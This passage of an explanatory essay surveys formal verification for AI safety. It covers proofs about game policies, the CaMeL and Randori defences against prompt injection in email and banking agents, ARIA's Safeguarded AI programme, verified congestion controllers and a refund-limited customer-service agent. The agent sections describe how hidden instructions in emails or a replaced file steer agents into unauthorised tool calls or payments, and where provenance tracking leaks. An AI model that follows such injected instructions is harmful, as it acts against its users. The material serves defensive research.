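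VIPER also produced a tree that scored perfectly on Atari Pong. Bastani and colleagues proved a form of local robustness for the tree, but could not prove that it never loses, because they did not have the exact rules for how the game moves the ball and the other paddle. Extracting a tree makes a policy easier to analyse, but proving that it never loses still requires a fully specified domain.

The proof is about the tree, so it holds even if the tree doesn't copy the network faithfully. The harder condition is that a small tree must be able to play well. Garrido Merchán's small networks needed long lists of exceptions even for reduced versions of Connect Four and Othello.

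### A Connect Four program with six proofs

Language models can also write a readable policy as ordinary code. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) had GPT-4 and Claude write a Connect Four player as a set of small, separate rules. Each rule requests or blocks certain moves with a given priority. Completing a line of four has a priority of 20,000 and blocking the opponent's line has 19,900, so the program chooses to win when it could do either.

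The researchers used a *model checker*, a tool that explores every possible continuation, to look for weaknesses. In one game it found, the opponent had three discs in a diagonal with both ends open, and the program could block only one end. The language model could not identify the mistake, but after the researchers explained it, the model wrote a rule that prevents such positions.

The finished program won every game against three online opponents. Two of them, like the program, always play the same way, so repeating those matches would have reproduced the same game.

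The model checker could not handle the whole game, so Berzack and Katz chose six openings, each a fixed sequence of moves by both players. They proved that after each opening the program wins whatever the opponent does next. They acknowledge that it can still lose in games that start differently.

An adversary can avoid all six openings by making a different early move, so the proofs put no limit on the program's exploitability. A complete check may still be feasible. Böck's computer labelled every Connect Four position in about two days, and a program that always gives the same reply in a given position can reach only a small fraction of them. The checking tool, rather than the game, probably kept the proofs from covering more openings.

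### Agents that read hostile text

Nobody can completely specify the domain of an AI assistant that handles email, because its inputs are ordinary language. Such an assistant is an *agent*, a language model that acts through *tools*, which are functions for tasks such as sending messages or making payments. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Nobody can write a logical definition of a good reply to every email, but developers can define the narrower property that text from outside never determines which tools the agent uses.

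CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, enforces this property by separating planning from reading. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A *privileged* model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
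2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a *quarantined* model, which reads the email but has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. The address came from an email, so a security rule can require the user's approval before the agent sends anything to it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the resulting guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent can make only the tool calls that the program provides for, whatever the email contains and even if the quarantined model does exactly what the attacker wants. Like the guarantees for games, this one covers every opponent, although the domain as a whole has no complete rules.

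Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the data that passes through the program. An attacker cannot add a payment to the program, but might change the address the quarantined model extracts or influence which branch runs. The security rules are supposed to limit the damage, but someone has to write and maintain them. Willison also worries that users who have to approve too many actions will start approving everything.

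*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in how CaMeL tracks the origin of data. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a line of code that depends on a secret changes it. But a line that doesn't run can also reveal information about the secret. Suppose a program clears a flag only if an account balance is low. If the flag is still set afterwards, the balance must be high, yet CaMeL treats the flag as public. An attacker can't insert such code, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text. The gap therefore matters only if the program happens to contain something similar.

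CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, so Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that the language's tracking is sound, even for code that a model writes while the agent is running. The theorem does not rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes, and it holds only if developers label data sources correctly.

### What the restrictions cost

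Garby and colleagues compared Randori, an agent written in their language, with CaMeL on 16 banking tasks. They ran each task three times with GPT-5.2 and counted only the attacked runs that finished.

| Agent | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, security rules off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, security rules on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, security rules on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

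With only 16 different tasks, these completion rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points or more. Even so, CaMeL's security rules seem to block a lot of useful work for little extra protection, since they almost halved the number of completed tasks and stopped one additional attack. The benchmark's attacks are only a sample, though, and in two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the task would never contain, so control-flow integrity was generally enough. The rules are meant to stop attacks that target the calls the program does contain.

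Other comparisons also find a large loss in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, though a small share of attacks succeeded against it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without security rules on teams of agents and found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning without seeing the data.

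Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the program has to anticipate what might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The adapted agents kept at most 57 per cent of leading models' performance.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the protection comes from removing abilities. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) summarises a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. In effect, the developers narrow the domain until they can guarantee something about it.

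The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that text which one agent correctly treats as untrusted can reach another agent as part of its instructions. They restore control-flow integrity by sending instructions and data through separate channels. CaMeL also has no language for requirements about a whole run, such as that a task eventually gets done. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic to express them, which also allows checks before the program runs.

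*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to their target. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but its protection depends on correct security rules, and it reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of five models.

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues could block this attack by forbidding the agent to act on anything it reads in a file, but then the agent could not do what the user had asked. Tracking where data came from doesn't help, because the user had told the agent to trust the file.

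## Which restricted AI deployments could be certified?

CaMeL's makers gave up some of an agent's abilities in exchange for a guarantee. Advocates of *guaranteed safe AI* want to make such exchanges the normal way to deploy powerful AI systems, and many of them would start in narrow domains. Tegmark and Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), and Dalrymple and colleagues described a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

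- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a certificate that others can check

In the game of 21 stones, the rules are the world model and the argument about multiples of 4 is the certificate. To certify a drone or a machine that synthesises DNA, someone must first write the world model and the specification, and critics doubt that anyone can.

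### The case for proofs

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, and an attacker needs only one. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* cites Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can run the same kind of search. Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in concluding that patching can't keep up. But a proof does remove a whole class of bugs, regardless of who is looking for them.

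The main objection to proving software safe used to be cost. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would soon build provably safe software quickly and cheaply. The AI-written proofs about Signal and 123 open-source libraries suggest he was right, at least for software with a clear specification.

DARPA, a US military research agency, also tested verified software components such as seL4 on real systems, including a manned helicopter. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the components withstood sustained attempts by teams of attackers to break them.

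### What a proof leaves out

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software of NASA's Perseverance lander for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails to software, so flawless software would still leave the other 80 per cent. The same argument applies to the helicopter, because the seL4 theorem is about a kernel and would still be true if the helicopter crashed.

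Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful would require a model that predicts what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated than that one.

The advocates themselves give a more modest example, a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that requires comparing sequences with a list, not simulating bodies. Dickson's objection doesn't apply to this version, but an adversary can look for a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. The property is provable because it covers only the listed sequences, although people care about the unlisted dangerous ones too.

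Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers should design new systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify existing ones. This is how seL4's makers succeeded. The approach works when designers control everything the proof depends on, as they do with a kernel but not with a virus or another driver.

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (Mike Dodds, 2025) raises the objection for software rather than physics. Dodds thinks that verifying a system with a good specification is "*not difficult, merely expensive*", but that few systems can have one. A useful specification is mathematically simple, helps people reason about the system, has a clear boundary between inside and outside, is agreed on by designers and users, and changes little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels can have one. Dodds's main example of a system that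 can't is a web browser.

Galois uses bugs in Firefox to argue for proof, though one of its own researchers considers browsers impossible to specify. These positions are compatible because a program without a full specification can still have provable properties. For example, the Rust compiler rejects ordinary programs that could cause memory errors, whatever the programs are for. Someone could likewise prove that a browser never corrupts its memory without being able to specify everything a correct browser should do.

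A certified deployment also has to stay narrow. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that anyone can turn an AI tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answers. A certificate for the tool wouldn't cover that agent.

### ARIA changes course

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Later evidence supports this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that when language models translate requirements from ordinary language into logic, the result is usually well formed but often means something else, in which case a proof based on it gives false assurance.

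The largest changes of plan came at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led, started in mid-2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains with mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a verified check on what it may do.

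Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for abandoning that plan. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools, which general-purpose AI agents can use. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely to arrive in time. ARIA therefore decided to focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) adds that feedback comes much faster in information technology, which matters if time is short.

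The tools part was fully funded by May 2026. For the applications part, ARIA offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a security product, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. AI verifies the product, and a separate team attacks it with AI tools. The attack is a good idea because the attackers can exploit whatever the proof omits. The latest deadline for proposals was 31 October 2026. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may fund none in a given round, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The whole programme ends in late 2027.

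ARIA has started where specifications exist and the environment is a computer. This should not be read as an admission that physical modelling failed, since ARIA did not give that as a reason and still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices. Ammann also accepts one of Dickson's practical points, that people who rely on a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system they are using.

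Other researchers have studied the machines that AI runs on. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods researchers in June 2026. The same month, Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarised a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance.

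RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a possible design for a data centre that would run fixed software with as few features as possible, have little connection to the outside and admit few people. Its builders would use formal methods for the most critical components. RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response, and acknowledges that the restrictions make it unsuitable for most others. The proofs would cover components around the model, such as those that control what enters and leaves, but not the quality of the model's answers.

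### A learned controller for network traffic

Congestion control is a useful test of the advocates' plan because the controller is small and takes a few numbers as input, but it works on a network that nobody can model completely.

A computer sending data over the internet has to estimate how busy the route is from how long acknowledgements take to return and how many packets get lost. Its *congestion window* limits how much data it can have in transit at once. A window that is too small wastes capacity, while one that is too large makes packets queue along the route, so delays grow and some packets get lost.

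Most controllers follow rules that people wrote, such as those of TCP Cubic. Orca adds a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Cubic keeps adjusting the window, and at regular intervals the network picks a number *a* between −1 and 1 and corrects the result:

> window = 2^(2*a*) × Cubic's window.

The network can therefore shrink Cubic's window to a quarter of its size or make it four times as large. The network bases *a* on recent measurements of throughput, lost packets, queueing delay, acknowledgements and timing. Training rewards high throughput and penalises loss and delay.

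Orca often outperforms hand-written controllers on average. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, looked for cases where it fails, using artificial patterns of changing capacity. They found two kinds of failure:

- **Noise.** Orca used one test link well until the researchers altered its delay measurements at random by up to 5 per cent. It then kept the window small even when the measured delays were low, and left much of the link unused. Ordinary measurement errors can be this large.
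- **Bad states.** On another link, with no added noise, Orca's sending rate collapsed after about 17 seconds and stayed low for a long time. Delays were short and Cubic asked for a window of more than 100, but the network kept cutting it to less than 50. It was therefore choosing values of *a* below −0.5 when it should have let the window grow.

The noise was random, so someone who chose the errors deliberately could do more damage. Anyone able to delay acknowledgements slightly might manage it.

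Yang and colleagues then trained controllers to meet properties that a verifier can check. For example, the controller must not enlarge the window if queueing delay has been long for some time. The verifier uses interval bounds, as in the certified training of image networks.

A yes-or-no result gives little guidance for training, because an untrained network nearly always fails. Suppose the window must not grow, and the verifier calculates that its change lies between −6 and +4. If further training narrows that range to between −6 and +1, the network still fails, but it is closer to passing. The researchers' method, C3, therefore measures how far the calculated range extends beyond the permitted one and includes this distance in the reward. The network learns both to perform well on average and to keep its worst case within the permitted range.

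A controller that C3 trained for a performance property cut 95th-percentile queueing delay by up to 78 per cent compared with Orca, while using a similar share of the link. One trained for robustness was much less sensitive to noise. Here, a worst-case guarantee did not require worse ordinary performance, unlike in image classification. Orca's worst cases were common enough to matter in ordinary use, which may explain the difference.

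The certificates hold on large parts of the input range, but not all of it. If a property mentions only queueing delay, the verifier checks a range of delays but keeps the other measurements fixed, so the property might fail at a different loss rate. The certificates also cover only one decision at a time, so a controller that shrinks its window whenever delays are long can still share a link badly with other traffic.

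*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, over longer runs, another learned controller called Aurora eventually raises its sending rate when network conditions are excellent and eventually lowers it when they are poor. An earlier version of the verification tool, whiRL, could not determine whether either property held. The new version also found conditions in which Aurora does not lower its rate at the next step even though the network is congested. The guarantee therefore allows a delay, during which queues can build up.

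Neither result models the other people who share the network. A property about what happens when network conditions stay excellent or stay poor is of little help if an attacker keeps changing those conditions by sending traffic in bursts.

### Five deployments

The following table applies the same five questions to this controller and four other systems.

| Deployment | Inputs bounded? | Specification exists? | Environment model trusted? | Verifier scales? | Can an adversary act outside the model? | Strongest guarantee now available |
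|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advisory | yes | yes | partly | for single advisories | yes | Proof that some networks keep aircraft apart, if the intruder flies as assumed |
| Learned congestion controller | yes | partly | no | for single decisions | yes | Proof that the controller adjusts its window or rate in the right direction, under stated conditions |
| Code-writing model behind a proof checker | no | for some programs | mostly | yes | yes | Proof that each accepted program meets its specification on every input covered |
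| Customer-service agent with fixed tools | no | for tool calls | partly | for tool calls | yes | Proof that the agent never makes a forbidden tool call |
| Go engine | yes | yes | yes | no | only by attacking the computer | Proof that every move is legal, but no useful limit on how often it loses |

The number of favourable answers is a poor guide to which systems to certify. The Go engine has the best answers to four of the questions but the least useful guarantee, because the size of the search alone is enough to prevent a better one. The code-writing model has the strongest guarantee despite its unbounded inputs, because the checker examines the model's output and can disregard the prompt.

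For the collision-avoidance advisory, the equations of motion are reliable, but the intruder's behaviour is an assumption. A shield based on Teuber and colleagues' invariant could probably extend the guarantee to the networks that failed, but it wouldn't protect against false sensor readings or an intruder fast enough to force a collision. Regulators also limit how critical a learned component may be, which is a separate obstacle.

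### Code behind a checker

An attacker can get a code-writing model to write harmful code, but the checker will reject the program if it violates the specification. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model is compromised, as long as someone other than the model decides what the program should do. If the model also writes the specification and nobody reads it, the attacker can influence both the specification and the code. People also make mistakes when they write specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

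The article also estimates how the work grows with a program's size. The limited data suggest that the length of a specification is proportional to the length of the code, and that the length of a proof grows with the square of the specification. Taking seL4 as the reference, with 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of *n* lines would need

> 20 × (*n*/10,000)² person-years.

That is 2,000 person-years for 100,000 lines of code and 320 million person-years for the 40 million lines of Linux. According to the article, the most plausible speed-up from AI over the next few years is three- to tenfold, which looks too cautious given the Signal proofs.

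The formula may still explain which proofs AI has produced first. If the effort depends mainly on the length of the specification, "does not crash" is easy to prove even for a large library, because the requirement stays short however much the library does. Anthropic and its partner proved mostly requirements of this kind. Proving that a large program meets a full description of what it should do might still take a lot of effort, and somebody would have to read that description.

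People also have to use the verified program. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic. Few organisations adopted it, partly because programs written for OpenSSL, the usual but unverified choice, would have needed rewriting. AI can probably do much of that rewriting, but operators of critical infrastructure may be slow to replace software that works.

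### An agent that can issue refunds

A customer-service agent reads whatever customers type, so nobody can bound its inputs or define a correct reply. But its tools are ordinary functions with a few arguments, and a developer can write rules for those. CaMeL enforces such rules and also limits how outside text can influence the agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that checking actions at run time is the only approach in the field demonstrably used in production, but that these checks look only one or a few steps ahead.

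Suppose a shop's agent can look up orders and issue refunds. A small program between the agent and the payment system could enforce three limits: no refund exceeds the price paid, each order gets at most one refund, and refunds total at most £5,000 a day. The shop can then lose at most £5,000 a day through refunds, however someone manipulates the language model. This limit holds against every customer, and the only software that needs verifying is the small program and the payment system's use of it.

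The rules can't establish whether a parcel arrived damaged, so a customer can still lie and get a refund that the rules allow. They also don't stop the agent from promising in writing something the shop doesn't owe. An attacker who claims £5,000 every morning leaves no money for honest customers, so the shop needs a person who can approve further refunds.

Blocking bad actions may not be enough even without such an attack. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. The review calls this loss the "verifier tax". For example, refusing a refund protects the shop's money, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to help the customer, and no rule about single tool calls can guarantee that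 it will.
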